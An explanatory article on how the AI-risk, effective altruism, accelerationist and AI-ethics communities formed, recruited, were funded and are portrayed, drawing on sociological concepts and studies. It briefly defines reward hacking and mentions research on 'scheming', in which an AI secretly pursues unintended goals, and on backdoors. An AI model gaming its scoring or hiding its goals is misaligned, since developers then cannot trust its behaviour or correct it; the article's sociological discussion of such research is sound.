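# Communities around AI hype and AI risk: how they form, recruit and are portrayed

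## The groups in question and the concepts needed to study them

Since the early 2000s, several communities have formed around the expectation that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will transform human life or end it. The best known is the AI-risk community, a set of overlapping networks of people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and organise to prevent it. Other groups expect equally large changes and welcome them, while some researchers and activists think both the hopes and the fears are inflated. Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The AI-risk community has no membership list, but its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and policymakers in Europe and the United States have turned to them for solutions, as *Field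 building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes. This influence has drawn attention from sociologists, journalists and political critics, some of whom compare the community to a cult.

### The groups

Rationalists aim to reason better, above all by noticing cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) and by treating beliefs as probabilities that should change with the evidence. They began to worry about AI early. They gather on LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, on blogs such as Astral Codex Ten, and at meetups, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the 2024 survey of Astral Codex Ten's readers, 35% chose the label "liberal", 30% "social democratic" and only about 20% "libertarian", although outsiders often take rationalists for libertarians. Han, in *Rat Traps*, calls the survey the closest thing the community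 has to a census, but it covers only one blog's readers, and members disagree about who belongs to the community. *Rationalist community*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists "rationalist-adjacent" and "post-rationalist" among the names that people near the edge give themselves.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. Its members meet in student groups, at conferences and on their own online forum, and many also read the rationalist blogs. Part of the movement accepts longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists therefore give great weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and many rank AI as the largest. Many effective altruists have other priorities. In one round of the *EA Survey*, the movement's own poll, before 2024,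 38% of respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, 21% only to a nearer-term one, 26% to both kinds and 16% to neither. By 2024, animal welfare had joined the highest-rated causes for the first time, according to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*.

Professional AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to detect and contain systems that don't. They work at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and at public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone when they set out to collect the field's papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*; the newest work often appears as preprints or LessWrong posts. The field took many of its founding ideas from effective altruists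 and rationalists, but researchers need not belong to either movement. The field's boundary is disputed. The simplest definition counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include studies of discriminatory hiring software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

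Campaigners for a pause want companies or governments to stop training the most powerful AI systems, at least temporarily. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Groups such as PauseAI have since held street protests and lobbied legislators for a pause. Many safety researchers share the campaigners' fear but oppose a pause, and some work for the companies whose training the campaigners want to stop.

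Accelerationists want AI developed faster. They include investors, startup founders and an online movement called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which is based on the social network X and whose name plays on effective altruism. A milder variant, d/acc, favours speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves. Accelerationists agree with the AI-risk community that AI will be enormously powerful, but disagree about what follows from that. The two groups' readerships overlap enough that, Han reports, some critics see rationalist blogs as a way people fall into e/acc.

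AI ethics critics focus on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of data-labeling workers. They publish at the conferences on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both founded in 2018. They come from the social sciences and critical theory more often than AI safety researchers do. They argue that talk of an AI utopia or apocalypse draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting today. The wider field of AI ethics research extends beyond these critics, and much of it takes no position on the risk of human extinction.

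### "Hype" and "doomer"

"Hype" means publicity that promises more than a technology can deliver. Ethics critics apply the word to companies that oversell their products, and also to the AI-risk community, because they see its warnings about uncontrollable machines as a darker version of the same sales pitch. They use "criti-hype" to mean criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. Bristow and colleagues list several ways such warnings can help the companies. A frightening product looks powerful, which attracts recruits and investors, and an executive who calls for rules on future machines can look responsible while avoiding rules on present ones. None of this refutes the warnings, since a company can profit from a true one. People worried about AI risk reply that their critics have dismissed real progress with phrases such as "spicy autocorrect", a description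 that no longer fits AI systems.

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to cause human extinction or something close to it. Accelerationists use the word as an insult, often for anyone who wants to slow AI down, and some of its targets have adopted it half-jokingly. This loose use obscures the difference between someone who expects catastrophe, putting its chance at 95%, and someone who puts it at 5% but may want the same precautions.

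### More than two camps

Labels like these encourage a picture with two sides, in which "safety" people fear a future superintelligence and see a technical problem, while "ethics" people care about present injustice and see a social one. Bristow and colleagues challenge this caricature but grant that it has some basis. People near the safety pole think developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people near the ethics pole consider that negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Much of the quarrel over money and urgency follows from this disagreement. The values differ too, with safety work leaning towards the greatest good for the greatest number and ethics work towards those who carry the heaviest burdens.

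Dividing people into two camps fails because opinions on AI differ on many questions, and a person's view on one does not determine their views on the others. Someone may think AGI is near and still see concentrated corporate power as the main danger, or doubt that machines will escape control and still want strict regulation. Accelerationists, open-source developers, security specialists, regulators and most people outside the rich countries fit neither camp, and people on both the political left and right worry about uncontrollable AI. The usual terms also carry assumptions. Calling bias a "near-term" problem implies that it will soon pass, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match is not a safety issue. *Views on AI aren't binary* is openly a plea for bridge-building and withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot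 check every charge it reports, but its argument that opinions vary in many ways does not depend on those references.

Publication data give mixed evidence on how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences down to 6,442 on safety or ethics, used keywords to sort them by field, and mapped their co-authorships. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. That figure probably overstates the overlap, because a single stray keyword can place an author in both fields, and each additional paper increases the chance of a stray match. Even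 so, it suggests that the two groups are not fully separate.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" were characteristic of the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" of the safety papers. Concerns about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance appeared in both. The two groups of papers have grown more alike over the years, chiefly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allow that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Some of the contrast they found comes from their method, because they took the ethics papers from two ethics conferences and the safety papers largely from safety labs. Neither dataset covers bloggers, campaigners or accelerationists, whose numbers and loyalties are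 much harder to establish.

The division between ethics and safety is also a fairly recent way of describing the field. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treated work on both as one wave of activism, and included OpenAI, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute in the same list of new organisations.

### Three concepts from social science

An *epistemic community* is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, wrote that members of such a network share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging knowledge, and a policy project. Haas wanted to explain why governments facing technical uncertainty, such as over the ozone layer, sometimes adopted the views of a small group of experts. Members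 need not be natural scientists, although Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research looked only at groups of scientists.

Ahmed and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety. They argue that communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", and they trace how it sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. This community clearly has the features Haas describes. Its members value the survival of humanity, believe that a capable system with the wrong goals could escape control, give weight to forecasts and forum arguments as well as to experiments, and want policies that reflect these views. But Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods, leaving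 out the recognised authority in Haas's definition. The omission matters for AI because people disagree about whether anyone has expertise about machines that do not yet exist. Belfield used the same concept for AI researchers and engineers in general, whose expertise is easier to accept. His cases include the 3,000 Google employees who in 2018 signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense. Google then declined to renew the contract.

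A *frame* is the angle from which a text presents an issue. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what would solve it. A frame works through omission as much as through emphasis. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 lives for certain, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, 22% preferred it.

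*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) shows that the word "safety" has at least two frames in American AI policy. In the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the problem is harm during ordinary use, including discrimination, and the remedy is narrower use of data and independent audits. In SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024, the problem is mass casualties or enormous financial damage, the causes are malicious users and the systems themselves, and the remedy is a set of duties for the developers of the largest models. An AI model could meet the requirements of either document and fail those of the other. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the second frame by asking whether a deepfake used by an abusive partner is not "existential" for the woman it depicts. Companies also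 have their own frames, and De (2026) describes corporate "safety" as a strategic discourse shaped by those with the resources to steer public understanding. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader.

A *scientific or intellectual movement* is an organised attempt to change what a field studies, or how it studies it, against the field's current expectations. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) treat such attempts as similar to social movements. They propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers are dissatisfied with the prevailing ideas, and more likely to succeed when it has money, jobs and places to meet recruits, and presents its ideas in a way that suits the people it wants to win over.

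AI safety matches most of this. It has had wealthy donors, and its student groups and forums bring newcomers into lasting contact with members. Its advocates also found a way to present it that suited engineers. Roytburg and Miller credit a paper by AI researchers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning philosophical worries into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The proposition about high-status thinkers fits less well. Nick Bostrom, who helped found the field, was a philosopher at Oxford, but Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school and built an audience online. AI ethics would also count as a movement, since it has its own conferences and institutes and a quarrel with mainstream computer science.

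### How a belief spreads and whether it is true

At least one leader of the AI-risk community took an early interest in this sociology. Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, interviewed Frickel for the institute's website (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. He said good ideas are necessary, but the ones that win have champions who build networks and alliances. His example was climate change, where those who deny the problem organised first and the scientists had to organise in reply. Sociologists can describe both sides with the same theory, even though only one is right about the climate.

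How a belief about AI spread also does not settle whether it is true. Donors, student groups and a charismatic founder can promote a correct warning as well as a false one, and the fact that critics hold conferences and accelerationists run social media accounts does not refute their beliefs either.

How people came to hold a belief affects how strongly their agreement counts as evidence for it. Suppose that a person is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten people judged the claim separately and all endorsed it, their agreement would multiply the odds in its favour by two to the tenth power, or 1,024. If nine of them simply copied the first, it would multiply the odds only by two. Real communities lie somewhere between these cases. Han describes rationalist bloggers as drawing largely on one another, with the same few books in the background. To the extent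 that this is accurate, a hundred bloggers who agree about AI provide far fewer than a hundred separate judgements. Recruitment matters too, because people who already find a danger plausible are more likely to make a career of studying it. These are reasons to give less weight to the number of people who agree, but their arguments still need an answer on the merits. The same reasoning applies equally to ethics critics who cite one another and to investors who share a stake in the technology.

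Researchers can try to limit deference when they collect opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to answer from their own model of the world instead of deferring to others. This may remove some conscious deference, but it cannot remove the influence of years of shared reading.

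## How the AI-risk community grew from a forum into a funded field

Much of the AI-risk community's shared reading goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, but the worry about AI is older. Wang points to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable. No organisation or profession grew out of that essay, but the AI-risk community acquired both after 2000, along with a great deal of money.

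### An institute, a set of essays and a forum

In 2000 Yudkowsky, then aged 20, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The founders at first wanted to build a superintelligent machine as soon as possible. Yudkowsky changed course within a few years, after concluding that such a machine would not share human goals unless someone worked out how to give it them. The institute took donations and paid a few people to think about the problem, but academic computer scientists mostly ignored its work.

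Yudkowsky reached a wider readership with several hundred blog posts, written between 2006 and 2009, on probability, cognitive bias, evolution, physics and AI. Readers call them the Sequences because many build on earlier ones. They began on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and moved to LessWrong when that forum opened. Most of the posts are not about AI, but they introduce ideas that his argument about it relies on. Those on evolution describe a process that produces intricate designs with no regard for the creatures it shapes. Others warn against assuming that a non-human mind would think like a person. A reader who accepted these lessons already held several premises of the case that a superintelligent machine could be highly competent and indifferent to people. This helps explain why a forum about reasoning produced so many people who worried about AI.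 According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field.

LessWrong readers could comment and vote on posts, so someone without a degree could earn a reputation by arguing well. Readers also began to meet in person, and rationalists who moved to the Bay Area often shared group houses, especially in Berkeley. People found friends, partners and often colleagues through these houses and meetups. Social life and work still mix. *Open Thread 375*, a notice to readers of Astral Codex Ten, lists meetups from San Jose to Singapore and Ahmedabad and also advertises a Berkeley fellowship in AI safety with a $12,000 stipend.

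### The alliance with effective altruism

Effective altruism began separately, around 2010, among philosophers and students at Oxford and Cambridge. Its early members gave mainly to causes like malaria nets and deworming. The sociable, technical community in the Bay Area and the philosophical one at the English universities then grew closer. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Shazeda Ahmed, lead author of the 2024 study of AI safety's epistemic culture, describes them as the movement's two centres.

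Effective altruists became interested in AI risk through their method of comparing causes. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, asks how important a problem is, how tractable it is and how few people already work on it. With eight billion people alive, a grant that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, and longtermists would also count all the future generations that extinction would prevent. Hardly anyone worked on AI risk in the early 2010s, so one more researcher seemed likely to achieve more there than in a crowded field.

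The calculation depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can check. A charity that gives out bed nets can count the children who sleep under them and compare their health with that of other children, but a donor cannot observe whether a grant made extinction less likely. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a handbook chapter on these donors, similarly argues that the harms may appear only in the future, so funders get little useful feedback on which strategies work.

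Donors therefore rely heavily on expert judgement. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving. They also report that some members want to direct what researchers find out, an ambition that is contested within the movement. Donors have more room to do this in AI safety than in tropical medicine, because AI safety has few other funders and a single donor can largely decide which questions the field studies.

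Some critics think the effective altruism movement conceals its interest in AI. Ahmed cites the researcher Mollie Gleiberman, who separates a "public" effective altruism of widely appealing causes, such as animal welfare, from a "core" of more contestable ideas, such as AI risk. In her account, the public causes bring the core ideas in with them. The charge of concealment is hard to sustain, because the movement's main careers site promotes work on AI risk and its survey publishes members' priorities. Ahmed asks only how many people know about the difference between the public causes and the core ideas when they join.

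### Academic standing and large donors

Effective altruists brought money and recruits, but AI researchers still had little respect for work on AI risk. This began to change in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the benefits and dangers of AI. Belfield calls the conference a landmark. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, led to a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. By then, computer scientists who raised the long-term risks of AI could cite a Berkeley professor rather than a blog.

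Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, raised its annual spending on AI safety from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 total was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Donors who feared advanced AI were thus helping a laboratory that wanted to build it, a tension that *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* also describes. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

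For a few months in 2022 the field had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund. Its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud. The fund granted an estimated $32 million to AI safety before the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to give money back.

### Jobs in companies and government

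In the early 2010s companies such as DeepMind offered people who wanted to work on AI safety more money, time and prestige than universities could. OpenAI and Anthropic later hired many more. By 2023 the community also had some authority in corporate governance. That November the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reported that all of the board's non-employee members had connections to effective altruism. Altman returned within days, and two of those members left the board.

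Governments followed in 2023, when Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Both recruited from the same small group of specialists. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then became head of safety at the American institute. Sociologists have begun to study such careers. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper from August 2026, maps collaborations on AI safety publications and finds that people with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial worlds.

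From about 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI turned their research into products, they restricted what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Meanwhile, the community's founding institutions shrank. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024, and MIRI turned from research to policy and public communication the same year.

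### The study of one "AI safety epistemic community"

In a 2024 study in the journal *First Monday*, Ahmed and colleagues examined how the community develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. Ahmed told Overthink that the work began at Princeton in 2022, when she and four colleagues used the FTX Future Fund's grants to find out who did AI safety work. They then examined the forums, careers sites, forecasts, papers and contests through which ideas about AI risk spread. A talk notice from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes their companion project on the working practices of alignment specialists, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

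Ahmed and colleagues claim that there is now one "AI safety epistemic community", and they support this by examining four sites where it recruits members and produces knowledge.

Forums and career advice bring people into the AI-risk community and give them a common background. Ahmed noticed that many members came from computer science, engineering, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy, and that they read the same few books. The 80,000 Hours job board then directs them to employers, from nonprofits to OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. People post research on the forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they believe time is short.

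*Forecasting* assigns dates and probabilities to events such as the arrival of AGI. Forecasts give donors and job-seekers a number to plan with when experiments cannot settle when a technology will arrive. Forecasters can score one another's predictions about next year's AI systems, but not about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to score a forecast of survival that turned out to be wrong.

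Research papers turn the community's worries into technical work. People working on alignment try to find out what humans value, encode it in a system and test whether the system behaves accordingly. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* describes how experimenters make a speculative danger concrete, for instance by building a small artificial setting in which a model misbehaves. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur outside the laboratory.

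Prize competitions pay people, including outsiders, to work on the community's questions. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered $100,000 for plausible visions of a future with advanced AI, another contest offered $20,000 for arguments about AI safety, and the FTX Future Fund announced prizes for essays that would change its views about AI. Prizes can attract criticism that a group would not otherwise hear, although the organisers choose the question and the judges.

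The sites reinforce each other. Forecasts with short timelines make a career in AI safety seem urgent, new recruits write papers and forum posts, and other forecasters read them. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that judging the community's claims requires understanding the culture that connects those claims to its moral convictions.

The same donors, forums and careers advice recur at all four sites. This is good evidence that they form one community with shared institutions, but weaker evidence that its members share beliefs. Ahmed told Overthink that most of her interviewees were earnest, and that not all of them accepted longtermism or called themselves effective altruists. In 2019, before the study began, she had already met people who wore the movement's branded clothing but said they only liked the community. The researchers began with grantees chosen by an effective altruist fund, so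 the study probably gives too little weight to safety researchers with other funders, such as a university engineer who tests the reliability of self-driving cars.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, describes a much more varied group, with members in many countries and professions, including AI developers who would lose money under strict regulation. He thinks this variety should make outsiders slower to dismiss the community. Some of this variety comes from counting people who share the community's concerns but have never identified with it. Frazier directs a Center for Law and AI Risk, so he is not a detached observer. Neither is Ahmed, who argues in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that a niche set of ideas has captured policymakers' imaginations and receives far more money than work on AI's everyday harms. The two descriptions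 are compatible, because people in many countries can hold an idea while donors and employers in two or three cities decide who gets paid to work on it.

### How many people and how much money

By the most widely used count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated a total of 400 for 2022. For the 2025 count, the author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the relevant staff at each from its website. The technical list has 70 organisations and the non-technical list has 45. Fitted curves suggest that the number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

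These figures are rough. The count covers people at organisations that the author recognised as working on AI safety, so it misses academics who study the same problems under another name, and readers pointed out that it left out many Chinese groups. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical staff there, but the list has 10. Other entries are too high. The list includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work is on AI safety, and one organisation appears twice. The non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute, whose researchers are among the best-known critics of the AI-risk community. Some of the growth since 2022 may also come from a more thorough search. A range of several hundred to a few thousand is a safer estimate than 1,100.

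Funding is just as hard to add up. Coefficient Giving alone has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", Transformer reports. A public dataset that runs to June 2026 lists about $764 million in AI safety grants since 2005, including $335 million from 2024 onwards. It attributes so much of the recent money to governments that the rest is too little to include Coefficient's $205 million, so it probably misses some grants or defines the field more narrowly. The dataset shows that the field no longer depends on philanthropy alone. It records $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, another British agency, and investors have separately put about $268 million into safety startups.

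This growth weakens one of the original arguments for entering the field. Ahmed points out that 80,000 Hours recommended AI safety partly because so few people worked on it, and that the problem is no longer neglected. Supporters can answer that a few thousand people is still a small number for a danger to everyone alive. Both are right, because "neglected" can compare the work being done with how much was done in the past or with how much the problem deserves. People who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about how much work it deserves.

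### The case that the field is too closed

Transformer argues that AI safety researchers built their own world outside universities, where they can train, get funding and publish without meeting many people who disagree with them. One of its examples is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of advanced AI models and began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer found that people generally handle such ties in good faith, but argues that the ties at least create the appearance of conflicts of interest.

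Personal ties save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited a team, told Transformer that hiring someone he knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. Someone who expects AGI in two years will find it hard to justify waiting for peer review.

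The same ties can let mistakes through. Transformer's best example is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its answers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers from AI safety ignored mainstream conferences and "rediscovered" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. But insiders do sometimes pull back from a fashionable idea. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its own interpretability work.

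Studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, have drawn a similar objection. Some researchers compared them with experiments of the 1970s in which scientists, hoping to find language in apes, read too much into the animals' signs. They also noted that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon wrote most of the scheming papers. The critics take the risk seriously themselves and want better experiments, which makes their objection stronger.

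The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has therefore paid for criticism of the field it supports, including its own role there. This makes it less likely that the article exaggerates the problem to harm the field, but it also illustrates the problem, since even a prominent critique of shared funding relied on that funder's money. Transformer's later piece *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds a political drawback, which is that the community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition of ordinary people.

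### What maps of the research show

Roytburg and Miller's map of conference papers provides a partial test of whether safety researchers are unusually closed. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, either safety or ethics, compared with the roughly 50% expected if researchers in two fields of similar size paired at random. Safety researchers collaborated with each other 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers did so 68.2% of the time. By this measure, safety researchers are not much more insular than ethics researchers, who most often accuse them of insularity.

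Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among authors, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors, as in many sciences, and little of it from the division between the fields. Another of their tests gives clearer evidence of distance. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

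Their data also show that much safety research takes place outside the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Between 2020 and 2025, 9,634 authors at these conferences had only safety papers among their matching work, roughly sixteen times the number of full-time technical workers in the 2025 count. Many of them wrote a single paper, often on a subject such as resistance to manipulated inputs, and may never have read LessWrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise found that safety papers most often discuss poor design choices, unreliable benchmarks and systems that fit their training data too closely, while only a minority discuss runaway superintelligence. One of the two authors assigned the categories alone, from titles and abstracts, so the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain.

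Neither map includes blog posts, so both omit researchers who publish only on LessWrong. The maps are therefore evidence against the claim that AI safety research as a whole is closed, but they do little to test whether its forum-based core is closed.

Safety and ethics researchers have stayed apart partly because ethics researchers think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from the other side, that engineers can rarely work out from calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that the groups often share conferences and committees but misunderstand each other, so each reinvents the other's ideas. Roytburg and Miller think the split has also affected policy, and that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias. This is overstated, since the report they cite, the *International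 AI Safety Report* of January 2025, has a section on bias.

### The reply that academia was slow

Defenders of the community can say that it built its own institutions because universities would not accept it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their reaction to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. American federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research. Universities also could not afford the computing power to train the largest models, and companies do not let outsiders examine the internals of their best models.

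Peer review in computer science is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Reviewing is unpaid, and so many overworked referees have used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, a leading conference, issued a statement condemning the practice. Some critics of the AI industry also distrust mainstream journals and conferences, including Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the special issue of *First Monday* in which Ahmed and colleagues published. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), they argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. If they are right, sending every LessWrong post to a mainstream conference would not guarantee independent scrutiny.

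This reply explains the past better than the present, because AI safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments, and Saphra says that academia has no shortage of students for it. Yet when Krueger asked researchers outside universities in 2023 why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. None of these reasons concerns rejection by academics. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, still admits people because existing members trust them, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough for admission.

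Researchers could get outside criticism without waiting for journals. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which they would publish their data and other research materials, let others verify their results, and disclose how they had tried to break their own claims. It presents these rules as a remedy for the reliance on trust and reputation that Ahmed and colleagues observed. The rules would help a sceptical outsider find an error in a forum post within days, but they would not pay for that work. In this field, the money still usually comes from a grant from one of the same few donors or a job at one of the companies under study.

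## How groups form around AI's promise

Companies that build advanced AI can afford to hire safety researchers because investors have given them enormous sums, much of that money for promises about machines that did not yet exist. Sociologists have studied such promises since the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. The field explains how strangers come to depend on the same prediction, and it applies to firms and investors as well as online enthusiasts.

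### How a promise becomes an obligation

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) followed expectations at three levels: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements.

The process starts with a broad promise, for instance that a new membrane will purify water cheaply. Funders, researchers and regulators take an interest and turn the promise into a specific target, such as a certain output at a certain cost by a certain year. The researchers now have to meet the target, but it also protects them, because cancelling the project would mean giving up a goal that others have accepted. When the date arrives, the backers compare the results with the target. Success brings more money and often a bigger promise. After a shortfall,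 the backers may tolerate the gap, accept a more modest promise or leave, and the cycle begins again with whoever remains. This can happen without anyone lying, since a firm that privately doubts a technology may still invest in it because its rivals have.

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject. Sociologists in this field call expectations "performative" because stating an expectation helps to bring about what it describes. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) quotes an early formulation, in which expectations attract allies such as investors and regulators and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". Nerlich also points out that these sociologists don't use "promise" in its everyday sense of a commitment that binds the person who makes it. A technology can hold promise even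 if nobody has guaranteed anything. Critics sometimes accuse an AI executive of breaking a promise when the executive had only made a forecast.

Brown and Michael (2003) observe in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, because investors cannot yet see whether it is useful. Vague promises also last longer than precise ones. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) contrasts insulin, which has one use and can plainly fail at it, with technologies whose backers can switch to a different use after a disappointment.

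### AGI as a company goal

AGI is about as broad a promise as a company can make. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*, pledged to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The following year, Sam Altman told an audience that OpenAI had no plan for making money, and that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. When people laughed, he said he actually believed it. The journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute (2024), argues that the pursuit of AGI took the place of a business model until OpenAI had products to sell.

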